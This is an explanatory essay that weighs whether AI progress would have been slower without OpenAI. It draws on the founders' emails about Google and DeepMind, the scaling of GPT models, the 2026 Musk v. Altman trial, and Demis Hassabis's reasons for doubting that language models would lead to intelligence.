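# Would AI have advanced more slowly without OpenAI?

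## The question, and the events it is about

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought modern artificial intelligence (AI) to a mass public. Its founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By then Google had its own large AI research group, Google Brain, and had owned the London laboratory DeepMind for almost two years. Whether AI would have advanced more slowly without OpenAI is a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would have happened if some event had not. It matters most to people who think advanced AI is dangerous, because if OpenAI sped up progress, it left everyone less time to prepare, even though its founders wanted AI to benefit everyone.

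One argument that AI would have advanced more slowly without OpenAI is that by 2020 Google and DeepMind had the researchers, computers and money to build a giant language model, a network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, but neither had built one on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that this was because people at OpenAI thought that simply making networks bigger would achieve a great deal, and people at Google and DeepMind mostly did not. On this view, OpenAI believed in scaling, published the proof that it worked, and then released a product that pulled the big technology companies into a race. Without OpenAI, Google would have had few close rivals and could have taken its time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further. According to his account, as reported by Windows Central, DeepMind's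 chief executive, Demis Hassabis, meant to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) before anyone else and then use the lead to make it safe, but OpenAI's founding ruined this plan. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after it was founded in 2015, so his account is second-hand.

The argument that AI would have advanced much the same without OpenAI begins with Google, whose researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Bigger neural networks work better, and anyone with enough computers could have discovered this. Computation also keeps getting cheaper, so sooner or later a team at Google, Microsoft or Facebook could have tested it on an ordinary research budget.

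Branwen's essay quotes a remark by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about the atomic bomb. Wiener wrote that scientists who know a problem has an answer are already about halfway to finding it, and that ability and laboratories are so widespread that others will repeat the feat within a few years. His point about others repeating the feat favours the people who think OpenAI was replaceable, but his point about knowing an answer exists favours their opponents, because OpenAI showed that there was one. Much of the disagreement is about how long somebody else would have taken to show it.

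### What happened, and how a language model works

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In the memo announcing Google DeepMind, Hassabis recalled that many people at the time thought general AI was decades away. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $400 to $500 million (Kopytoff, 2014, *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*). DeepMind became known for programs that played games. Google DeepMind lists among its early successes a program that taught itself 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score, and AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at Go.

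OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges, of which it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. The announcement contains no plan to build language models. OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google (Fortune, 2015). In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Sam Altman, one of the founders, recalls a group of 15 people who found it hard to decide what to work on. The 2017 results he singles out are a program that played the video game Dota, a small language model that had learned to recognize the sentiment of a text, and a method for training AI on human preferences.

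In June 2017, a team at Google published the transformer, the design that OpenAI would build on. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues) presented it as a way to improve machine translation. Earlier networks mostly read a sentence word by word, so a sentence of n words took n consecutive steps. A transformer compares every word with every other word at once and gives most weight to the relevant ones. Each layer takes the same number of consecutive steps however long the sentence is, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The team's larger model set a new record for English-to-German translation after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

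OpenAI's first GPT model followed in June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained a transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books. In this stage, called pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then slightly changes the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability, and repeats this throughout the text. After pretraining, the researchers trained the model briefly on each of 12 language tasks, and it beat the best previous results on nine. They acknowledged that others had already used the same two stages with an older kind of network.

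*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a good account of why learning to predict the next word might lead to intelligence. Branwen measures a model's error in bits per character, roughly the information it still lacks about each letter. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies lowers it to about 5, and learning spelling lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense, and people reach about 0.7. The later gains look tiny even when they reflect a lot of learning. For example, a model that always picks the right pronoun for Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it has to pick up facts and some reasoning to keep improving. But Branwen also admits that the argument had long felt like a magic trick. The approach might have needed more text than exists, or computers that nobody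 could build, so a sensible research manager in 2018 could have decided not to bet on it.

OpenAI scaled up its language models, using more parameters, text and computation with little change to the design. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, over ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained on eight million web pages. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, and no further training, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do three-digit arithmetic.

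The improvement was also predictable. Across models of many sizes, error fell along a smooth curve, of the kind researchers call a scaling law. With C for the computation used (in petaflop/s-days, a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second), the curve that Branwen took from the GPT-3 results is

error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about a tenth. Anyone who trusted the curve could work out roughly how much error a larger budget would remove, though not which new abilities would come with it.

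Other companies were also building larger models. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, Brown and colleagues list models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. All of these were dense models, which use every parameter on each piece of text. Sparse models use only a small part of theirs, so their sizes are not comparable. The three companies published after GPT-2 and may have been following it, and it was OpenAI that made the final tenfold jump to GPT-3. Money and hardware do not explain why OpenAI was the one to make it. Branwen pointed out that, by OpenAI's own estimates, GPT-3 took only about twice the computation that DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, in 2017. Unused capacity like this, which allows a sudden jump once somebody exploits it, is called overhang.

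A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. To address this in ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *What is ChatGPT?* (2022) describes the steps. The model first learns from example conversations. People then rank several of its answers to the same question, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the training program adjusts the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the launch that DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that also learned from human feedback.

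In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available model trained to reason in the way that is now standard. Such a model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and training rewards it for correct final answers, which are easiest to check in mathematics and programming.

According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace among the many companies that now develop AI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so both companies trace back to the announcement of OpenAI in December 2015. Without OpenAI, the same people might have done similar work elsewhere.

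### Three different histories

"Without OpenAI" can mean at least three things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

In the widest version, which is the actual question, nobody founds OpenAI. Sutskever perhaps stays at Google, the donors spend their money on something else, Microsoft has no such partner to invest in, and no group leaves to start Anthropic.

In a narrower version of the question, OpenAI exists but never scales up language models. It keeps working on video games and robots, which it might well have done, since its early plans were unsettled. This could have delayed language models more than OpenAI's absence would have. Without OpenAI, some of its researchers might have scaled up transformers at Google, but in this version they are working on Dota.

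In the narrowest of the three histories, OpenAI builds its language models and publishes its papers but does not release ChatGPT. Every rival still knows from GPT-3 that larger models perform better, but the public attention and the investment that came with it are missing. Altman's claim in *Ten years* that OpenAI's habit of releasing early versions became "the industry standard" is about this history and has little bearing on the other two. The same is true of much of the evidence about Google's reaction. Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and Hassabis told employees in the Google DeepMind memo that they needed to work faster. The memo does not mention OpenAI, but the timing suggests a connection.

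DeepMind built its chatbot Sparrow after GPT-3, and after OpenAI had published its own work on human feedback. Sparrow is good evidence that a chatbot was close at hand in a world where OpenAI had done everything except release one. It is much weaker evidence that DeepMind would have produced a ChatGPT if OpenAI had never existed. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an imagined history in which cloud companies sell crude language models as dull infrastructure, removes DeepMind along with OpenAI, so readers can't tell which company's absence made that history quieter.

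### Late for what?

The answer also depends on which event is meant. It could be the release of a product like ChatGPT, a chatbot that the general public adopts. It could also be the point when frontier systems, the most capable of their day, can do a given task, such as a programming job that takes a skilled person a full day. Or it could be the arrival of AGI. OpenAI's absence could have delayed these events by very different amounts.

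Suppose, with invented numbers, that in our world the chatbot arrives in year 0, the day-long programming job in year 4 and AGI in year 10. Suppose also that AGI needs more computation than anyone can afford before year 10, and that chips get cheaper at the same rate with or without OpenAI. Without OpenAI, the chatbot comes three years late. Researchers then start with better chips and skip some of the intermediate models, so the programming job comes in year 5, only one year late. The remaining work takes them four years, so they are ready in year 9 and have to wait until year 10 for affordable computation. AGI arrives three weeks late because the last training run needs some debugging.

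Changing one assumption changes the result. Most of the three-year difference could last until AGI if AGI depends on a long series of discoveries, each of which needs the one before, or if the chatbot is what persuades investors to pay for the chips. The second possibility is serious. Second Thoughts estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022, and ChatGPT appeared in the first year of that period. It is uncertain how much of the money would have come without ChatGPT, and people who are sure that OpenAI brought AGI closer by years, or not at all, have usually assumed an answer without saying so.

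### What different kinds of evidence can show

The founders' letters show why they wanted a rival to Google, but not whether that rival made a difference. Knowing how Google and DeepMind behaved while they were ahead would help answer that. Insiders' testimony is useful here, but people remember their own side as the careful one, and a laboratory that is patient when no product is in sight may become less so once there is money to be made. Outsiders writing at the time could be wrong too. Branwen recognized Google's lack of faith in scaling, but in the same essay judged it unlikely that GPT-3 would set off an arms race.

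Publication records are firmer evidence because they are dated. They can establish that another group had a result by a certain month, though the group may have had it earlier without publishing it. Independent results matter most here, meaning those a group reached without seeing OpenAI's version and without staff who had worked on it there. Most results after 2019 were not independent in this sense. For these, the best measure is the copying lag, the time a rival took to match something OpenAI had published. The copying lag tends to understate how much later the result would have come without OpenAI, because it leaves out the time the rival would have needed to think of the project and believe in it. It can also overstate the delay, because OpenAI had hired people who might otherwise have done the work for the rival.

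That makes careers part of the evidence, along with the plans of companies such as Microsoft that had money to spend on AI, because both bear on who would have filled the gap. Formal models of technology races address the claim about caution. They can show under what conditions an extra competitor makes everyone cut corners, but they give no dates. The history of invention offers a base rate for how often two or more people have made the same discovery at about the same time, and how far apart in time they were. Estimates in years have to combine all of this with a good deal of judgement, and two estimates are comparable only if they concern the same history and the same arrival.

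## What OpenAI's founders wrote about Google and DeepMind

OpenAI's founders discussed Google and DeepMind in private emails, many of which are now public because the founders fell out. Elon Musk, who supplied most of OpenAI's early money, left its board in February 2018 and sued the company and Altman in 2024. The lawsuit put much of the correspondence on the court record, and OpenAI published more of it in March and December 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* presents both batches in date order. Each side had reason to pick emails that helped its case, and the founders often moved difficult discussions to the phone, so the record has gaps. The emails are still better evidence of what the founders believed than their later accounts, because in 2015 none of them knew how important OpenAI would become.

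### The emails, 2015 to 2018

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and pay its researchers like start-up employees. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it "for individual empowerment", with safety as a basic requirement.

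By November the founders were drafting their announcement. Musk objected to a figure of $100 million because he thought it would sound hopeless compared with what Google or Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. In December he told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. The $1 billion figure and the announcement's language about humanity were therefore both partly meant to help with recruiting, though the private emails suggest that the founders also believed what they wrote about humanity.

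On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman passed on a rumour that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He acted as though DeepMind wanted to kill the new laboratory, and asked Musk whether he could raise their pay at once. That afternoon Musk congratulated the staff and told them that rival organizations had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

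Three weeks later, Musk received an email criticizing his public enthusiasm for open-source AI. The sender's name is redacted in the archive, but Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, an article on the trial exhibits, identifies him as Hassabis. Hassabis argued that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever partly agreed. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, openness would help unscrupulous people with a lot of hardware, so OpenAI should share less as it came closer to success. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, at least for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

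In February 2016, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a real general intelligence would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. A few days later Brockman, another founder, asked how much to pay new recruits. Musk told him to offer more, because OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", though he gave no evidence that DeepMind had such a philosophy.

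In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed far more computation. He estimated that in as little as four years, overnight experiments might be large enough for a real chance of "waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm, which could take another two to four years to find. He also expected that within three years robotics would be completely solved and programs would consistently win programming competitions. Neither happened by July 2020. Sutskever was asking for money, as Altman had been in 2015, so he had reason to make these advances look close. He also proposed a different route to AGI from the one OpenAI later took. He put most weight on self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other, and listed Dota and a robot hand among the main projects. The founders wanted to beat Google, but at this stage they were trying to do so with games, which were DeepMind's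 speciality.

The founders needed more capital to pay for more computation, and they spent that summer discussing a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to have initial control, which he said would change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever wrote to him and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the letter in full. Sutskever reminded them that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and for the same reason they would not accept a structure in which Musk could "become a dictator" if he chose to. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motive. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would not fund OpenAI any further until they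 committed to staying.

The letter clarifies the founders' objection to Google. Sutskever and Brockman were afraid of any one person controlling AGI, and by then they thought their own project could give someone that control. A second laboratory controlled by one person would not remove the danger, and might only add another person who could end up controlling AGI.

Musk lost his remaining confidence in OpenAI during 2018. In January Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, sent him a chart of submissions to a leading conference on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). Google had 83, and the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded it and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy agreed that OpenAI could not raise money on Google's scale. He argued that a laboratory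 that can't compete but keeps publishing may make things worse, because Google can copy its advances and apply them with far more computation. He and Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would pay for it.

Brockman disagreed about the prospects. He wanted OpenAI to expand and to keep the moral high ground, which he thought included being unwilling to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In April Altman sent Musk the draft of OpenAI's charter. It committed OpenAI to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, and to start helping that project instead. The draft's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. So the founders had thought about the dangers of a race. But the promise would have applied to DeepMind only if they decided that it shared their values, and the 2017 letter suggests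 that they would have found this hard.

On 26 December 2018 Musk wrote that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. Nine days earlier Altman had told him that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and hoped to have a good dialogue bot the following year. In early 2019 OpenAI presented GPT-2, and by March Altman was discussing an investment of several billion dollars. Musk had allowed for a dramatic change in resources, so this does not refute his forecast. But he was a founder who knew OpenAI well and had just received a report on its language work, and he still did not see what would soon make it important.

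### What the plan assumed

In his first email, Altman assumed that AGI was coming whatever anybody did, and that Google would end up in control of it unless somebody else got there first. Building AGI faster would have been an odd way to protect the world if it could have been prevented, and there would have been less reason to set up a competing laboratory if Google had no special lead.

The belief that AGI was coming anyway doesn't settle whether OpenAI sped it up, because something can be inevitable without having a fixed date. Altman claimed that nobody could stop AI, but even if he was right, OpenAI could have brought it forward by a month or by ten years.

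His plan even tended to speed up AI. Suppose that Google, left alone, would have built AGI in 2040. A rival could beat Google by building it in 2039, or by slowing Google down so that it missed 2040. The founders slowed Google a little when they hired Sutskever away from it. In 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who was close to Musk, suggested slowing Google deliberately. According to Digitpatrox, she told Musk there was little chance of a good future unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could do so "in a meaningful way". If the founders couldn't slow Google, they could only win by making AGI arrive sooner than it otherwise would have.

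The founders could reasonably have accepted the risk of AGI arriving sooner. Someone who thinks Google's control of AGI would be a disaster may prefer a safer owner in 2039 to Google in 2040. But in their emails, the founders wrote a good deal about who would win the race and very little about how much sooner it might end because they had joined it.

### Was Google really alone?

The founders' belief that Google would otherwise control AGI matters for the counterfactual as well as for their motives. If several other companies were close behind Google in 2015, the argument that it could have taken its time without OpenAI is much weaker.

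Musk testified in 2026 that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). According to TweakTown, he put Google's share of the world's AI talent at three-quarters or more. Karpathy gave a much lower estimate in January 2018, when he wrote that Google owned "about a third of all research". Even this looks high beside the chart he had just sent, which showed 83 Google submissions to a conference that received more than 900 that year, or under a tenth of the total. Submissions are a poor measure of quality, and companies do not publish everything, but a company with three-quarters of the talent would probably have had a larger share.

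Google's lead in computing power was much greater. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips on which researchers train neural networks. He estimated that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. DeepMind had fewer than its owner's wealth would suggest, with about 50 chips for each researcher and another 5,000 rented from Brain for AlphaGo. Sutskever had heard that Brain's large experiments used up DeepMind's quota. These figures are guesses by an outsider who was asking for more chips, and they date from a year and a half after OpenAI's founding. But if they are even roughly right, Facebook was the only other company on his list with a comparable stock, and it had about a sixth as many chips as Brain.

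The founders knew that Facebook was their most obvious competitor. Musk had compared OpenAI's budget with Facebook's spending as well as Google's, and Facebook was bidding for some of the same researchers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), pretrial evidence indicated that in 2015 Musk and Altman set out to be safer than both Google and Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook. An April 2016 email in *OpenAI Email Archives* quotes Zuckerberg calling the idea of AI as a huge danger "farfetched".

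Microsoft and Baidu also had strong research groups. In December 2015, the month of OpenAI's founding, Microsoft researchers in Beijing won the main image-recognition contest with a network of 152 layers, about eight times as deep as earlier leading designs. They had found a way to let information skip past layers, a technique Google's transformer later used. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had hired Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, in 2014. At the end of 2015 its researchers presented Deep Speech 2, a single system that could learn to transcribe either English or Mandarin. Musk and Altman hardly mention either company as a competitor in the surviving emails of 2015. In emails from September 2016, Microsoft appears as a supplier, offering computation at a steep discount partly to attract developers to its cloud.

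Brockman made another list in January 2018, when he was defending OpenAI's record to Musk. Besides two headline demonstrations, one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI, he named eight results that practitioners admired. Three came from Google or DeepMind, one from Nvidia, one from Facebook and three from graduate students. He had a reason to favor the students' work, since two of them worked at OpenAI by then. Even so, his list suggests that Google did not have all the talent in the field.

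On this evidence Google was the clear leader in 2015, with the most computing power and one of the strongest research staffs, but it had several capable competitors. The founders had a better case if they meant AGI in particular, because DeepMind was openly aiming at it, while Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu mostly wanted better products and better scores on established tests. Without OpenAI, Google would have had few rivals for AGI in the first years, though the other companies had the means to compete once general systems began to look profitable.

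### The trial of 2026

Musk's case against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft came to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying a charity by turning it into a business. The court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had accelerated AI, but several witnesses talked about why they had founded it.

Musk traced OpenAI's founding to an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), he recalls asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He says Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk told the court that this remark was the reason OpenAI existed, and that he had wanted an open-source nonprofit, the opposite of Google. His memory of this private conversation may well be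 accurate, but Altman's email of May 2015 gives a different starting point and does not mention Page. Altman has also complained about how people remember that year, saying in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that one of the many dinners about AI in 2015 "gets mythologized forever".

Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead that trying looked hopeless, as Wang reported. If so, the founding was less certain than the founders' strong feelings make it look, and a slightly more discouraged Altman might have dropped the idea. Musk might then have tried something else. By November 2018 he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight and was planning to challenge DeepMind through Tesla, according to emails that Digitpatrox quotes. Musk's money and the fear of Google would have existed without OpenAI, so if nobody had founded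 it in 2015, some later and smaller version could easily have appeared.

Other evidence in the case also showed how much Hassabis preoccupied Musk. Brockman testified that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" In 2016 Musk compared DeepMind to a team in the Super Bowl and OpenAI to one in the Puppy Bowl, a televised game for puppies. Later he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because it reduced the sense of urgency. This message was awkward for Musk's lawyers, who were arguing that the nonprofit form was a sacred promise. It also suggests that by then he was judging OpenAI's structure by how fast it let the laboratory move.

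Both sides had reasons to make Google look formidable. Musk's case was stronger if OpenAI had been founded to protect the public from a dangerous company. OpenAI's lawyers, according to The Decoder, argued that OpenAI had to restructure because competing with DeepMind was so expensive. No party gained by telling the jury that Google's lead had been exaggerated, so their agreement about it adds little to the evidence in the emails. The witnesses' accounts of their own motives need similar caution. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk testified that the only way to keep AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was a for-profit.

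On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, according to WMOT (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit for suing was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The verdict therefore doesn't support or undermine anyone's account of why OpenAI began. Musk said he would appeal.

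### Musk's second thoughts

Two months after the verdict, Musk gave an interview to Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, published on 23 July 2026. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he repeated that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had "more or less a monopoly on AI". He also mentioned Anthropic's split from OpenAI and called Anthropic the current leader in the field. He said these events had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", which "wasn't really my intention".

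This admission is striking because Musk had given OpenAI no chance of mattering in 2018. It also fits the concern Hassabis raised with him in January 2016 that the founders' approach might increase the risk. The remark is a little more believable than praise for himself would be, because Musk was criticizing a decision he usually claims credit for.

Musk had reasons to say this, though, because he had just lost to OpenAI in court and now owned one of its competitors. He concluded that a person can be sad about the acceleration or "join the club", which excuses his own AI company. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* similarly describes his decision to look on the bright side of AI as suiting his interests.

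Musk also has no special knowledge of what Google, or the people who founded Anthropic, would have done without OpenAI. He gave no estimate of the time involved. He weakened the claim by saying that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", which implies that AI would have accelerated without OpenAI too.

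## How DeepMind worked when it was ahead

Hassabis, whom OpenAI's founders were trying to beat, says he wanted to develop AI slowly. Before GPT-3 he ran DeepMind, the best-known of the few laboratories openly trying to build AGI, so without OpenAI his wishes could have mattered a great deal. His statements and DeepMind's conduct in those years are the best evidence that AI would have advanced more slowly. But DeepMind came late to language models mostly because its leaders doubted that a machine could become intelligent by reading, and much less because of caution.

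### What Hassabis says he wanted

In August 2025 Hassabis told The Guardian that, if he'd had his way, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and perhaps cured cancer. Crouse reported in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (2025) that Hassabis also said leading laboratories had systems with abilities like ChatGPT's before OpenAI released it, but held them back because of faults such as hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes make.

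He expanded on the remark in the spring of 2026, when an interviewer read it back to him in Cleo Abram's *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*. He said that ideally the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of AGI, in an effort like CERN, the physics laboratory that many countries run jointly, and made sure they understood each step. He thought this might have taken one or two decades longer, but that narrow systems like AlphaFold would have given people new medicines, materials and sources of energy in the meantime.

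He also saw benefits in the faster pace of development. He told Abram that the public now gets to use AI that is only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, which lets society adjust in small steps. He also said that no company can fully understand its systems until millions of people have tried them.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. A delay of one or two decades, as in his ideal history, might therefore have put AGI off until some time between 2040 and 2050. But he was describing what he would have liked, and OpenAI's absence would not have brought it about. A joint effort needs everyone with enough computers to join, and Facebook or Baidu would have had no more reason to do so if OpenAI had never existed. Without OpenAI, a single American company would most likely have developed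 AGI.

If DeepMind had only kept its chatbots private, the public would have had to wait for something like ChatGPT, but DeepMind could have continued training better models. AGI would have come much later only if the researchers had also slowed down their own work, as the CERN plan would have required.

Hassabis made similar remarks several times at Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one, and he said "I think so". He added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world accepted at least some minimum standards. In a newsletter quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), the writer Robert Wright objected that it was easy to support a pause on that condition, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree. At the World Economic Forum's own session, Hassabis said that a slower pace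 "would be better for the world". The moderator, Minton Beddoes, replied that Hassabis and the other speaker, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, could do something about that.

### Games, simulated worlds and proteins

According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis recalled telling investors in 2010 that DeepMind would first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He expected to solve intelligence with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out, receives a reward when they go well, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more.

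The game-playing program AlphaZero shows how far this could go. As Hassabis described it to Abram, AlphaZero began with only the rules of a game and played 100,000 games against itself, choosing moves at random. DeepMind trained a second version on those games, and it learned which moves tended to win. The second version then played its own games, which were used to train a third. After 16 or 17 rounds, the program was better than the world champion. It needed no examples from people, so it could discover moves that no person had thought of.

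DeepMind then moved in two directions, one of which was science. Hassabis said AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 was his signal to turn to problems like protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment could take years. DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict one in seconds, so in a 2021 meeting Hassabis proposed predicting the shape of every protein known to science, about 200 million of them, and giving the results away. More than three million scientists have used AlphaFold.

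He can fairly present AlphaFold as an example of what a slower world would produce, but DeepMind built it when OpenAI was already competing. His suggestion about cancer is optimistic, given that he said in the same interview that a drug takes about ten years to develop and only about a tenth of candidates get through all the clinical stages.

The other direction was simulated worlds. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, describes this work in *What just happened?* (2026). Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had warned about the dangers of AGI before the company existed, had recently set up two unusual teams. One worked on AGI safety. The other, a secretive group that some colleagues called the "danger team", tried to build AGI. It trained AIs to control virtual bodies, and for a while it was developing a huge game world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and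 eat each other, repeating parts of evolution. Ngo doesn't think anything came of Gaia. Both teams had trouble recruiting because few researchers at DeepMind took AGI as seriously as Legg did.

Ngo recalls that the only people at DeepMind who worked on language in 2018 and 2019 did so inside game worlds, for instance by training virtual characters to follow written instructions. This is an overstatement, because in November 2019 Jack Rae and colleagues at DeepMind published a transformer with a longer memory and tested it on the text of old books. But DeepMind had nothing like OpenAI's programme of building a series of language models, each much larger than the last. According to Ngo, DeepMind's leaders paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. Hassabis and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, were scientists with firm ideas about which discoveries would lead to AGI, and they saw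 the GPT models as engineering.

### Why Hassabis doubted language models

Hassabis's doubts about language were long-standing and carefully considered. He discussed them with the historian Sebastian Mallaby after ChatGPT came out, according to UX Magazine's excerpt from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Hassabis used to ask himself how much a person would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know quite a lot but probably wouldn't understand how the physical world works. They could read about weight, but they would need to have picked things up to know what a glass would feel like in their hand.

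An AI of the 1990s might have stored the sentence "A dog has legs", but it had no way to connect the word "legs" to the legs in a photograph. Researchers call this the grounding problem. Hassabis concluded that an intelligent machine had to experience the world, either through a robot's body or in a simulation. DeepMind's original business plan had already listed the view "that language is intelligence expressed" among the field's mistaken ideas.

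His second reason was that he had assumed human behaviour was almost infinitely varied, perhaps something like 10^50 bits of information, so no collection of text could cover more than a tiny fraction of it. He now thinks the figure is nearer 10^13, because the internet holds about fourteen trillion words and those seem to be enough to capture most of what people do. He told Mallaby that, based on his first estimate, he would have expected training on the whole internet to give a pathetic result.

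He now calls grounding "the first thing I misjudged". Language turned out to contain more information about the physical world than he had expected, and the people who rate a chatbot's answers add some more because they have bodies and experience. He also told Abram that he had expected language to need one, two or three more breakthroughs.

These are respectable arguments that many good researchers shared, but none of them is an argument for caution. Hassabis avoided large language models in 2018 because he expected them to be too weak, not because he feared they would be too powerful.

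Some of his staff disagreed even then. Ngo remembers Jan Leike, a safety researcher, giving a talk at DeepMind in 2019 in which he argued that AGI was about six years away, for reasons much like those in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Almost nobody there except Legg seemed sympathetic. So people at DeepMind had heard the argument for scaling before GPT-3, but it hadn't changed what the company did.

### How Gopher began

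Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, changed DeepMind's direction. He had worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, and he moved to DeepMind after OpenAI presented GPT-2 but before it announced GPT-3. At OpenAI he had been part of the early work on human feedback. In a passage of Mallaby's book that Ngo quotes, Irving recalled that when he and his colleagues had trouble getting language models to obey instructions, they decided to make the models stronger.

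According to the same book, Irving knew when he arrived that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, which means more than 15 billion parameters. He could not tell his new colleagues this, but he could tell them that DeepMind needed to do better, and they listened because he had seen the most advanced language research from the inside. He also reproduced for them "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI. It answered Hassabis's objection by arguing that people are grounded in the world and have put what they know into words, so a model that learns from their words gets much of the benefit of their experience without having any itself.

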